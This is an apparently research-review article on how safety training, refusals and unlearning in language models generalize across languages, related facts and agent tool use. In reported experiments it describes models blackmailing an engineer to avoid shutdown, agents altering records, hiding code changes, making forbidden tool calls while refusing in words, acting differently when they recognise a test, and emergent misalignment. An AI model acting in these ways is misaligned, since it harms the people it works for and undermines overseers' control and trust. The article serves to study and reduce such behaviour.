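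share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

A share of 100% would mean that harm in the other language moves the model along the English direction as far as harm in English does. The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. In six combinations, the share was negative.

Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite the translated prompts to suit local usage. The rewrites changed the share by less than three percentage points in 11 of the 12 combinations, so unnatural translations are unlikely to be the main reason for the low figures.

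These shares measure internal activity, not how often the models refused. There is also no comparison with a language such as French, in which the same models might refuse reliably, so we don't know how large a share is needed for refusal. Oppong and colleagues take their results as evidence against a universal representation of harm, at least for these four languages.

Their finding and Wang and colleagues' can both be true. Erasing or adding a direction tests whether the model uses the same mechanism to refuse in different languages, while the share measures whether harmful requests in each language trigger that mechanism. The model could use one mechanism for all languages even if harmful requests in Twi or Tajik seldom trigger it.

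Miao and colleagues' results suggest that languages share only part of the mechanism behind refusals. They looked for connected groups of artificial neurons that contribute to refusals in each language, and found that English had only a small part in common with each of the others. When they replaced the activity of this shared part with its average on harmless prompts, the rate of harmful answers in languages other than English rose from 31% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3 8B. Doing the same to an equal number of random connections had almost no effect. Before the intervention, languages that shared more with English tended to have fewer harmful answers.

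In signal detection theory, the model's discriminability (d′) is low in Tajik because it represents harmful and harmless requests similarly. Adding the English refusal direction doesn't necessarily improve d′, because the direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. Adding it to every Tajik prompt could block more requests for help with fraud but also more requests for recipes. A developer would probably need Tajik examples of both harmful and harmless requests to make the model better at distinguishing them.

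## Damage to neighboring and distant knowledge after unlearning

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes the intended spread of unlearning from collateral forgetting, the loss of facts the model was supposed to keep. In its example, a model that has unlearned that Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize should also fail to answer "What award was Einstein honored with?", because the answer is the same fact. If the model also lost the fact that Einstein was a physicist, that would be collateral forgetting.

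Similarity in wording alone doesn't determine which questions a model should stop answering after unlearning. A model that has unlearned the answer to a question about Einstein should still answer the same question about Marie Curie, even though the wording is nearly identical. The experimenter therefore has to decide which questions the forgetting should cover before measuring how far it spread.

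Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, make the distinction more exact by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. If A(x) is a model's chance of answering question x correctly, the collateral forgetting on x is

A_retrained(x) − A_unlearned(x)

The retrained model would normally fail the reworded question too, so the unlearned model's failure adds nothing to this measure. Because retraining takes so much compute, most experimenters compare the unlearned model with the original and rely on their own list of what knowledge should survive.

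Which related knowledge should survive unlearning is sometimes a matter of choice. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) gives the example of a model that must forget a person's face for privacy reasons. In that case, partly forgetting very similar faces may be desirable, because the model could otherwise use them to reconstruct the forgotten one.

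### How one training step affects other questions

Let f(x) be the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the correct answer to question x. Its gradient ∇f(x), in the sense used in calculus, lists how quickly f(x) changes with each of the model's parameters θ. An unlearning step of size η moves the parameters against this gradient:

θ′ = θ − η ∇f(x)

For a small step, the change in f at any other question x′ is roughly the dot product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters:

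f(x′; θ′) − f(x′; θ) ≈ −η ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses the same approximation to analyze how unlearning affects retained examples. The product of the two gradients serves as a generalization curve because it gives how much training on x affects the model at every other input.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the step size is 0.1. The gradients below are made up.

| Question | Gradient | Product with (2, 1) | Change in log-probability |
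|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's prize (to be forgotten) | (2, 1) | 5 | −0.50 |
| Einstein's prize, reworded | (1.6, 1.2) | 4.4 | −0.44 |
| Einstein's profession | (1, 1) | 3 | −0.30 |
| Einstein's birthplace | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| Marie Curie's prize | (−1, 1) | −1 | +0.10 |

The step multiplies the probability of the correct answer by 0.61 for Einstein's prize and by 0.74 for his profession. It doesn't change the probability for his birthplace, and it slightly raises the probability for Curie's prize.

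The dot product of the two gradients equals |∇f(x)| |∇f(x′)| cos φ, where φ is the angle between them. Unlearning one question can therefore badly damage the answer to another because their gradients point in similar directions, or because the second question's gradient is large, which makes its answer sensitive to many changes in the model's weights.

The dot product of the two gradients is the same in both directions, but the effects can still differ, as in the one-way transfer between languages, because trainers usually continue until the target is suppressed, however many steps that takes. The profession's gradient is shorter, so lowering its log-probability by 0.5 requires a step of 0.25, which also lowers the prize's log-probability by 0.75. Lowering the prize's log-probability by 0.5 lowered the profession's by only 0.30.

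The approximation can fail if the step is too large, because the gradients change along the way. If β is the fastest rate at which the gradient at x′ can change, the formula is sure to predict the right direction only when

η < 2 |∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)| / (β |∇f(x)|²)

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a similar limit on the step size guaranteed to leave a fact untouched. With β = 1, the limit is 1.2 for Einstein's profession and 0.4 for Curie's prize. It is zero for the birthplace, so no step is small enough to offer that guarantee.

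Many experimenters also use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter separately. Its first step moves every parameter by about the same amount, so the direction (2, 1) becomes (1, 1). The birthplace then gains and Curie's prize stays the same.

The formula is least useful for facts that the model knows very well. When the probability of the correct answer is close to 1, its gradient is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no loss. But the probability has almost no room to rise, so a large enough change to the parameters will probably lower it. Dolgova and Stich prove a related result for gradient ascent in linear regression. The extra error on a retained example, compared with retraining, grows in proportion to the square of its inner product with the deleted example, so a negative inner product does as much harm as a positive one of the same size.

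The gradients depend on the model's earlier training as well as on the two questions. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.2 3B unlearned one phrasing of an unsafe answer. Whether a similar phrasing also became less likely depended on the order of the model's earlier training.

If shared structure causes the damage, a model that keeps subjects more separate should be damaged less. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that unlearning is harder when the forget and retain sets are more entangled in the model's embedding space, but the splits it compared may also differ in other ways. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt kept the data the same and changed the model. They trained six small language models on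 English Wikipedia. For some fraction of each model's training, from none to all of it, biology articles could update only a few parameters reserved for them. The larger the fraction, the further apart biology and other subjects were in the model's hidden states.

All six models then unlearned biology. At the same level of forgetting, two unlearning methods did about a quarter as much damage to retained subjects in the most separated models as in the least separated one. With a third method, the damage was about three quarters as much, a difference within the margin of error. These results are fairly direct evidence that shared structure contributes to collateral forgetting, although the special training may have changed the models in other ways. Unlearning damaged medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology, more than the other subjects.

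### From the forgotten passages to unrelated topics

*RippleBench* (2025) defines the ripple effect of unlearning as a curve of the average change in knowledge at each distance from the forgotten concept. This curve is a generalization gradient. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured three points on such a curve. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics by text embedding and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. After unlearning each set, they tested the model on the forgotten passages, other passages from the same topic, and passages from the other nine topics.

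Su and colleagues measured the loss by perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probabilities to the words of a text. If perplexity doubles, the geometric mean of those probabilities halves. To check whether the rise reflected lost knowledge, they also wrote multiple-choice questions based on the passages. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after gradient ascent.

| Passages | Perplexity after unlearning, as a multiple of before | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
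|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Perplexity and accuracy both show less damage further from the forget set, but the damage declines in different patterns. On a log scale, which suits the formula for a single step, perplexity rose 81% as much for the same topic as for the forgotten passages, and 54% as much for other topics. Accuracy fell 39% as much for the same topic and 31% as much for other topics. Most of the decline in accuracy damage therefore comes just outside the forget set, and the accuracy lost on the same topic differs from that lost on other topics by less than one percentage point.

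Perplexity depends on every word in a passage, so part of the loss on distant topics may be damage to the model's ability to predict encyclopedic prose. Testing the model on text in a very different style would help show how large that part is.

Gradient ascent is also an extreme case, because it has no retain term. With negative preference optimization and a method called UNDIAL, perplexity on the forgotten passages rose to only 1.05 to 1.65 times its earlier value. The average damage still declined in the same order for both methods and in both models Su and colleagues tested. We would expect some damage to distant knowledge if many gradients in a network point in similar directions. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports an extreme example in two image classifiers early in training, where the cosine similarity between forget and retain gradients was 0.990 and 0.999.

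Removing certain topics also harmed the other nine more widely, and some topics were more easily harmed regardless of which topic was removed.

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before unlearning. For each pair of a forget set and a test set, they predicted the rise in log-perplexity on the test set as a share of the rise on the forget set. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, which depends only on the texts.

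In a test on Llama, they used only the relation between these averages to predict damage for topics the predictor had not been trained on. The rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for negative preference optimization and 0.60 for UNDIAL. Adding features such as text length and vocabulary raised the correlation to 0.54 for gradient ascent and 0.56 for negative preference optimization, but did not improve it for UNDIAL. Distance in an embedding is therefore useful for deciding which forget sets to examine first, but it leaves much of the variation in damage unexplained.

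### Close in the world and close in the model

Dahal and colleagues measured closeness in two ways. Their benchmark takes facts from Wikidata, a public database that links people, places and things by relations such as "director" or "capital of". The distance between two entities is the number of links on the shortest path between them. For each forgotten fact, they chose facts to retain that had the same subject but answers more than three links away from the forgotten answer.

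Dahal and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of the retained and forgotten questions. After unlearning with their own method, the quarter of retained questions most similar to the forgotten ones (average cosine 0.61) had an average answer probability of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the least similar quarter (average cosine 0.48). All the retained facts were supposed to be distant on the graph, so the graph rule would not have shown this difference. But the paper does not give the probabilities for each quarter before unlearning, and part of the gap may have existed already.

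They also prove that a training step that moves the representation of the forgotten question must move the representations of all sufficiently similar questions. The proof assumes a small step. It gives a minimum movement for near neighbors, which explains why close facts are at risk. It doesn't limit how far distant representations can move, so distant facts could still be damaged.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that unlearning should target knowledge associations, the links between questions and their answers. A model made to forget that Stephen King's first published novel was *Carrie* should lose its tendency to give that title after such a question, but still be able to produce the ordinary words around it. The paper represents the association by the model's next-word probabilities at the point where the answer begins.

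To measure how close a retained example is to the forget set, they used the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

where h is the example's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the forget set, and Σ describes how the forget set varies around that average. A difference counts for more in directions where the forgotten examples vary little. Xu and colleagues preferred this distance because it separated forgotten from retained examples better than two alternatives, so their choice did not depend on the damage.

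They plotted the drop in word overlap with the original model's answers against this distance and found that the closest retained examples lost the most overlap. This supports the pattern in the Wikidata experiment, but it is a trend across examples, with no separate near and far figures to compare with 0.75 and 0.85. The hidden states also came from a model that had already learned to refuse questions about the forgotten person, so some retained questions may have looked close because the model was already inclined to refuse them.

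*PrivUn* (2026) found that unlearning personal information also affected related data, but that the effect did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks. A developer who tried to preserve only what the model knows about the unlearned person's friends and colleagues might therefore miss other people whose data is affected.

Unlearning can also impair a model's answers to harmless questions that appear near mentions of the removed subject. *RA²* (2026) tests for this in models that have unlearned hazardous knowledge. One test adds a preface about a biology-related safety review, which should not change the answer to the question that follows. Some unlearning methods preserved performance on a standard test of general knowledge but failed when the same kind of task came with such a context. Ordinary test questions would not reveal this damage because they rarely mention the forgotten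 subject.

### Facts at the same distance with different losses

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested both intended spread and collateral forgetting in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* They extracted claims from scientific papers and wrote two sets of questions about each claim. A model that unlearned the claims using one set was also supposed to fail the other. It was supposed to keep its knowledge of other content in the same papers, and of claims in a similar paper that each paper cited.

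The table shows results for OLMo 3 7B on computer science papers. Paul and colleagues used gradient ascent with a retain term, training only a small set of added parameters in one version and the whole model in the other.

| Questions answered correctly | Before | After training added parameters | After training all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for unlearning | 94.2% | 58.2% | 55.6% |
| Same claims, reworded | 89.2% | 88.2% | 87.1% |
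| Claims in a similar, cited paper | 90.8% | 84.2% | 93.0% |
| Other content of the same paper | 83.5% | 72.0% | 85.4% |

With the added parameters, the model lost 11.5 points on the paper's other content, which it should have kept, but only 1 point on the reworded claims, which it should have forgotten. Damage that simply shrinks with distance in meaning can't explain this pattern, because a reworded claim is closer to the original than the paper's other content is. When all the parameters were trained, the loss on the other content disappeared, but the reworded claims still survived.

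The error rate also depended on the form of the question. After the training with added parameters, OLMo made no errors on 129 multiple-choice questions about the retained content of the same papers. But it was wrong on 62% of the questions about whether one statement explained another, often because it assessed both statements correctly but missed the connection between them.

Paul and colleagues then looked for papers with errors in both sets of claim questions. When they applied each of three methods to one set or the other, the effect spread to the remaining set for some papers but not for others. They conclude that this difference depends on the papers, not the methods. In most cases, the affected papers had fewer citations. Their explanation is that a model learns a rarely cited claim from few texts, so a small change can disrupt it, whereas many texts support a widely cited claim.

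This spillover is intended, because both question sets ask about the same claims. Collateral errors appear among the retained papers. Two of these papers were among the most error-prone in all six combinations of method and question set, and another four were in five of the six. Paul and colleagues attribute this mainly to fragile questions that depend on exact relations or phrases.

Two things weaken the evidence that some papers are more susceptible to spillover. First, OLMo missed 10.8% of the second set of claim questions before unlearning and 11.8% after unlearning the first set with added parameters. If the count for each paper includes every error, much of the apparent spillover may be errors that OLMo made before unlearning. Second, papers with more questions had more chances to show an error. The ten most error-prone papers averaged 27.6 questions each, and nine of them were above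 the 80th percentile for number of questions.

Still, a smooth gradient could hide real differences of this kind, as an average refusal rate can. Su and colleagues found such variation within their layers. Perplexity barely changed or even fell for some passages, while it rose by very large amounts for others.

One possible reason for the variation is that facts with a lower initial probability are more sensitive to a training step. If a model is choosing between two answers and gives the correct one probability p, the gradient of log p is 1 − p times the gradient of the difference between the answers' scores. Other things being equal, the log probability of a fact at 70% is therefore 30 times as sensitive to a small step as that of a fact at 99%. Two facts can be equally close to the forgotten one but differ greatly in how easily the model loses them. An experimenter could check this by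 plotting the damage to each fact against both its distance from the forgotten one and its probability before unlearning.

### The cost of protecting neighbors

One remedy is to put near neighbors in the retain set, where they act like the contrast examples in refusal training. Another is to change the unlearning step itself. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) proposes removing the part of each forgetting step that lies along the gradients of retained examples. The made-up model with two parameters shows that this can have a drawback.

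To protect Einstein's profession, whose gradient is (1, 1), we subtract 1.5 × (1, 1) from the forgetting direction (2, 1), which leaves (0.5, −0.5). With this new direction, the step size has to be ten times as large to lower the prize's log-probability by the same amount.

| Question | Original step | Step that protects the profession |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's prize | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Einstein's prize, reworded | −0.44 | −0.20 |
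| Einstein's profession | −0.30 | 0 |
| Einstein's birthplace | 0 | −1.50 |

The profession is now protected, but the reworded question is less than half as suppressed as before. The unprotected birthplace is damaged most. A real model has billions of parameters, so it offers many more directions that could suppress the prize with less harm. But the same problem can arise whenever a rewording of the forgotten fact overlaps with the protected neighbor.

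Xu and colleagues found something similar. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, to make Llama 3 8B forget facts about well-known people. They then changed the training to sample more often from the retained examples closest to the forget set. The table shows word overlap with the true answers, which should be high for neighboring facts and low for forgotten ones.

| Training | Neighboring facts | Forgotten facts, ordinary questions | Forgotten facts, adversarial prompts |
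|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| PPO, all retained examples equally often | 61.6 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| PPO, near neighbors more often | 67.7 | 13.5 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, all retained examples equally often | 65.3 | 14.0 | 31.5 |
| GRPO, near neighbors more often | 71.1 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

Favoring near neighbors preserved about six more points of neighboring knowledge with both algorithms, and forgetting improved on ordinary questions. But adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out the forgotten facts indirectly, recovered 5.7 points more with PPO and 2.5 more with GRPO. The gain in retention is larger than this increase in recovery, but a developer removing private or dangerous information might still find the increase unacceptable.

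Dahal and colleagues' method also trains the model to keep neighboring facts while it forgets the target. To test how much the choice of neighbors matters, they replaced some of them with random, distant facts. With 80% replaced, forgetting on multi-step questions that lead to the target rose from 0.22 to 0.36 (1 is complete forgetting), so the real neighbors had apparently helped the model keep its ability to answer these questions. But replacing 30% or 50% had no such effect, and the models in this test had forgotten very little even on direct questions, with scores below 0.1.

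Unlearning can damage neighboring facts much more when the retain set leaves them out. Dahal and colleagues used general questions as the retain set on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world facts. Their method lowered the score on the facts to be forgotten by 29 points, from 79.6 to 50.9, and the score on neighboring facts by 33 points, from 90.7 to 57.7. Negative preference optimization lowered the score on neighboring facts by only 4 points, but it lowered the score on the facts to be forgotten by only 10.

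Even a good retain set may protect only the facts it contains. Dolgova and Stich analyzed simple classifiers that unlearn by training on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. In the limit, a classifier that trains on the full retain set makes the same predictions on every retained example as a model retrained without the forget set. But the two can still differ on new inputs that overlap with the forget set. Developers therefore have to test neighboring facts that were not in the retain set. They also have to test in several languages, because testing only in the language used for unlearning can miss losses in others.

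Dolgova and Stich suggest replacing the random labels used for forgotten examples with predictions from a small model trained only on nearby retained examples. These predictions approximate those of a retrained model. In their tests on image classification, this brought the unlearned model closer to a retrained one, especially near the forget set. For a language model, the equivalent would be to replace a forgotten answer with the prediction of a model trained on the neighboring facts but never on the forgotten one.

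## From chat to agent work and other tasks

In the mailbox version of the bank fraud, the model works as an agent, pursuing a goal over several steps by calling tools. The task's aim and harm are close to those of the trained request, but the setting, tools and form of the output differ. A tool call is structured text that names a program and gives its inputs, so it looks nothing like a chat reply. A model that has learned to open its replies with an apology may not have learned to avoid calling a tool.

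The same idea applies to faults other than helping with harm. A model trained not to deceive people in conversation should also not falsify a record while it does office work.

### The same request with tools available

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of agent tasks. Only the instructions and available tools surrounding each request changed. The table shows the share of requests refused.

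| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
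| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

Instructions to behave like an agent made little difference on their own, but making the tools visible lowered refusal rates in every model, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in prose. The rates for chat and for runs with tools are not fully comparable, because a judge model assessed the chat replies, while the researchers assessed the runs with tools by checking for calls to the relevant programs.

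Any scale that compares only the requests would put the chat and tool versions at distance zero. A generalization gradient for refusals therefore needs a separate axis for context. Context also matters in animals, whose extinguished responses can return when the context changes.

The models' hidden states still carried information about harm when the models had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat, and used it to score requests made with tools. When they compared a harmful request with a harmless one, the harmful one scored higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. But at the same harm score, the models refused less often with tools than in chat, especially when the score was low.

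In signal detection terms, the tools seem to have raised the refusal threshold. If the models distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well with tools as without them, the threshold rose by 2.9 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.7 in Gemma 4 12B. Checking that assumption would require their refusal rates on harmless requests in both conditions.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat carries over to the matching task with tools. They wrote requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, for example by asking for protected data. The last three columns cover only requests that the model had refused in chat.

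| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all system prompts | Unsafe tool call, neutral system prompt | Unsafe tool call, system prompt with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

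Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen went on to make an unsafe tool call more than twice as often. Command R looks safest partly because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

Unlike Rodríguez and colleagues, this group also changed the wording, since the tool versions named specific tools, and this may explain some of the gap. In four of the five models, activity along the refusal direction was weaker in the tool versions. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models then called no tool.

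A model can refuse in words and still attempt a forbidden tool call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six commercial and open models on requests for restricted data, most of them written to get around refusals. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, and in 211 of these (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of the runs it refused. With safety reminders in the system prompt, the rate ranged from 1% to 31% across the six models.

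These percentages probably overstate the contradiction. In a third of the runs, the software blocked forbidden calls and notified the model, and a blocked model may well tell the user that it can't help. In other runs, a model may have read the data but withheld it from the user, although it had still opened records it should have left closed.

Much of the difference between models came from how often they used tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21% to 33%. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24%.

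### Training in chat, testing on agents

None of these comparisons controlled the training, so they can't show how far the effect of a particular set of training examples spreads. Anthropic has run experiments that do control the training. Its *Agentic misalignment* placed models in fictional situations that left them no ethical way to reach an assigned goal. Some models chose to do harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

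In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behavior in the Claude 4 models largely to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each took the unethical action, averaged over three test scenarios.

| Added training data | Unethical actions |
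|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Situations much like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations, with replies that also reason about ethics | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | 1% |
| Chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | About 1% |
| The same chats, without a final rewriting of the replies | 19% |

The advice chats are much less like the tests than the second row's data is. In the chats, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model, and there are no tools. Yet they worked far better than near-copies of the tests with plain good behavior, and matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. If suppression simply weakened with distance from the training inputs, the chats should have helped least.

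The content of the replies explains the results better than the distance of the inputs does. In the rewriting step, a model revised each reply to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Kim and Kim found something similar on a smaller scale, where specific reasons made refusals depend more on what a request was about.

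Training on situations that closely resemble the tests can also hide a problem. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

Kutasov and colleagues found two other ways to make suppression spread further. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this text was a conversation. Adding tools to ordinary chat exercises, where the model had no use for them, also substantially reduced misconduct in the agent tests. This fits the finding that models refuse less when tools are merely visible, since the training then includes that context.

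Other evidence suggests that ordinary chat training can leave agent behavior unchanged. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Training directly on agent tasks may be more dependable. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), models trained for safety on multi-step tasks with simulated tools kept 84% of the improvement after further training for helpfulness.

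### Reasoning from written rules

Developers have also tried to make suppression spread further by teaching models to reason from written safety rules before they answer. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, compared this with plain refusal training. They had GPT-4o reason about harmful requests according to written guidelines, kept the responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, and removed the guidelines from the prompts. Models trained on these examples had to reason this way without seeing the guidelines.

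They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The four kinds of unfamiliar requests were all disguised in ways absent from the training data.

| Model and training | Plain harmful requests | Unfamiliar requests, average of four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, refusals | 3.5% | 61% |
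| 8B, reasoning from guidelines | 0% | 16% |
| 70B, refusals | 1.5% | 69% |
| 70B, reasoning from guidelines | 0% | 15% |

More refusal examples didn't reliably help. The smaller refusal-trained model failed on 58% of the unfamiliar requests when its training included 800 harmful requests, and slightly more often when it included 5,000. Even the reasoning models failed on 68% and 58% of a fifth kind of unfamiliar request. Adding a guideline about that kind of disguise to the prompt cut those rates to 14% and 4%.

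Wang and colleagues argue that refusal-trained models have already learned enough to refuse the unfamiliar requests but rely on shortcuts instead. They sampled up to 128 replies per request and found that at least one was usually safe. This is weak evidence for their claim, because a model that refuses at random 5% of the time would almost certainly refuse at least once in 128 tries. The improvement after training on reasoning supports their explanation better, although the reasoning data also gave the model much more text to learn from.

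The reasoning models did slightly better on average in programming, mathematics and tool use, the tasks used to test helpfulness. Those tasks would not reveal whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful.

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, tested for over-refusal and for whether rules learned in chat carry over to agents. They had Qwen 3.6-27B write its own training tasks from a document of principles covering safety, ethics and helpfulness. The tasks came in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had authorized an action, so each pair contained something close to a contrast example. The model then graded its own answers. All the training was in single-turn chat.

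In the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, the rate of unethical actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8% after supervised training and to 9.0% after reinforcement learning. On AgentHarm's harmful tasks, the average score for carrying out the request fell only from 22.6 to 14.8. The training tasks were ethical dilemmas, which may explain why training helped more in scenarios where the agent faces a dilemma than in tasks where a user simply asks for something harmful.

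Over-refusal on XSTest went from 1.2% to 0.8% after supervised training and to 1.6% after reinforcement learning. These rates represent only three, two and four refusals, so the differences show little. AgentHarm's harmless tasks are more informative because they need the same tools as the harmful ones. The model's score on them stayed at about 77. When Zhang and colleagues removed the principles about helpfulness, misconduct fell further, but the score on harmless tasks dropped to 66.8.

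The effect of training depended partly on the model reasoning during the test. With reasoning switched off, the supervised version took unethical actions 38.4% of the time, ten times as often as with reasoning. That was less than half the original model's rate without reasoning, 84.0%.

There may also be a reason why safe behavior spreads less easily than skill. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, consider the function K that assigns the right behavior to each task θ. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in behavior to the change in the task:

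L = max ‖K(θ₁) − K(θ₂)‖ / ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

An agent that has learned the right behavior for one task and reuses it for another at distance δ can be wrong by as much as Lδ. For a class of control problems, and under some technical conditions, L can provably be far larger when the behavior must also be safe. This is plausible for an agent with access to a mailbox. "Write to everyone on this list" and "Write to everyone on this list as the bank's security team" are similar tasks, and an agent that ignores safety would do almost the same thing in both, while a safe agent would carry out the first and probably refuse the second.

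They also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-record tasks, with or without safety rules in GPT-5.2's instructions. On the training tasks, the imitation errors were similar, 16.5 with the rules and 15.8 without. On new tasks, the error rose to 25.9 with the rules but only to 16.9 without them. A larger model trained to reason about rules, rather than just copy actions, might do better.

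### When a model recognizes a test

All these results come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes one. Recognizing a test changes the context in a way the experimenter didn't intend. If training teaches a model to behave well in situations that look like tests, the good behavior will appear to spread to every new test, however different the tasks, but may not spread to real use.

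According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. A low rate of covert actions on unfamiliar tests is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also measures whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. Checking the model's reasoning for remarks about tests may not be enough, because what it learned about tests in training may affect its behavior even when it never mentions them.

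Recognizing a test doesn't always change behavior much. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for different employees had to balance honesty, confidentiality and completing their tasks. Agents that said they suspected a test made false or misleading statements in 34 of 41 cases (83%), compared with 66 of 89 (74%) for those that did not. The samples are large enough to rule out a big effect of suspicion but not a modest one.

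Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so the models could not have read about them. The models could still have noticed that the situations were artificial. Zhang and colleagues say that models recognizing tests is an open problem for their results, and their Qwen model is newer than the published scenarios.

Varying the task and its surroundings separately can show which one leads a model to call a task a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) ran tasks from real deployment and its own test scenarios in two simulated environments, one designed to be more realistic than the other. If a model calls a deployment task a test only in the less realistic environment, the environment must be the cause.

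New scenarios also help show how far suppression spreads. After developers had made progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic tested agents in other simulated workplaces and still found them altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

### Wide spread from narrow training

Training a model on a narrow fault can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to give incorrect advice on car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model's first suggestion was robbing a bank. Training on wrong answers in any of several other fields had the same effect, while training on correct answers did not.

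That difference must come from what the training answers have in common with the later misconduct. Similarity between inputs can't explain it, because a question about car maintenance is just as different from a question about money whether the training answer is right or wrong.

OpenAI's explanation is that training strengthens a persona the model already learned in pretraining. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and that became more active after training on incorrect answers. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misconduct, and subtracting it from the trained models reduced misconduct.

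Removing suppression in one area can also affect others. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used unlearning to stop models from refusing requests about a single topic, and found that they became misaligned in other areas too. Adding retain examples from the affected areas largely reversed this misalignment. It tended to be greater in areas whose internal representations overlapped more with the target topic's.

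Good behavior can spread widely too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), rewarding traits that benefit people improved results across more than 50 unfamiliar tests. In one comparison, two models had identical training except that 5% of one model's training computation went to health conversations with rewards for beneficial behavior.

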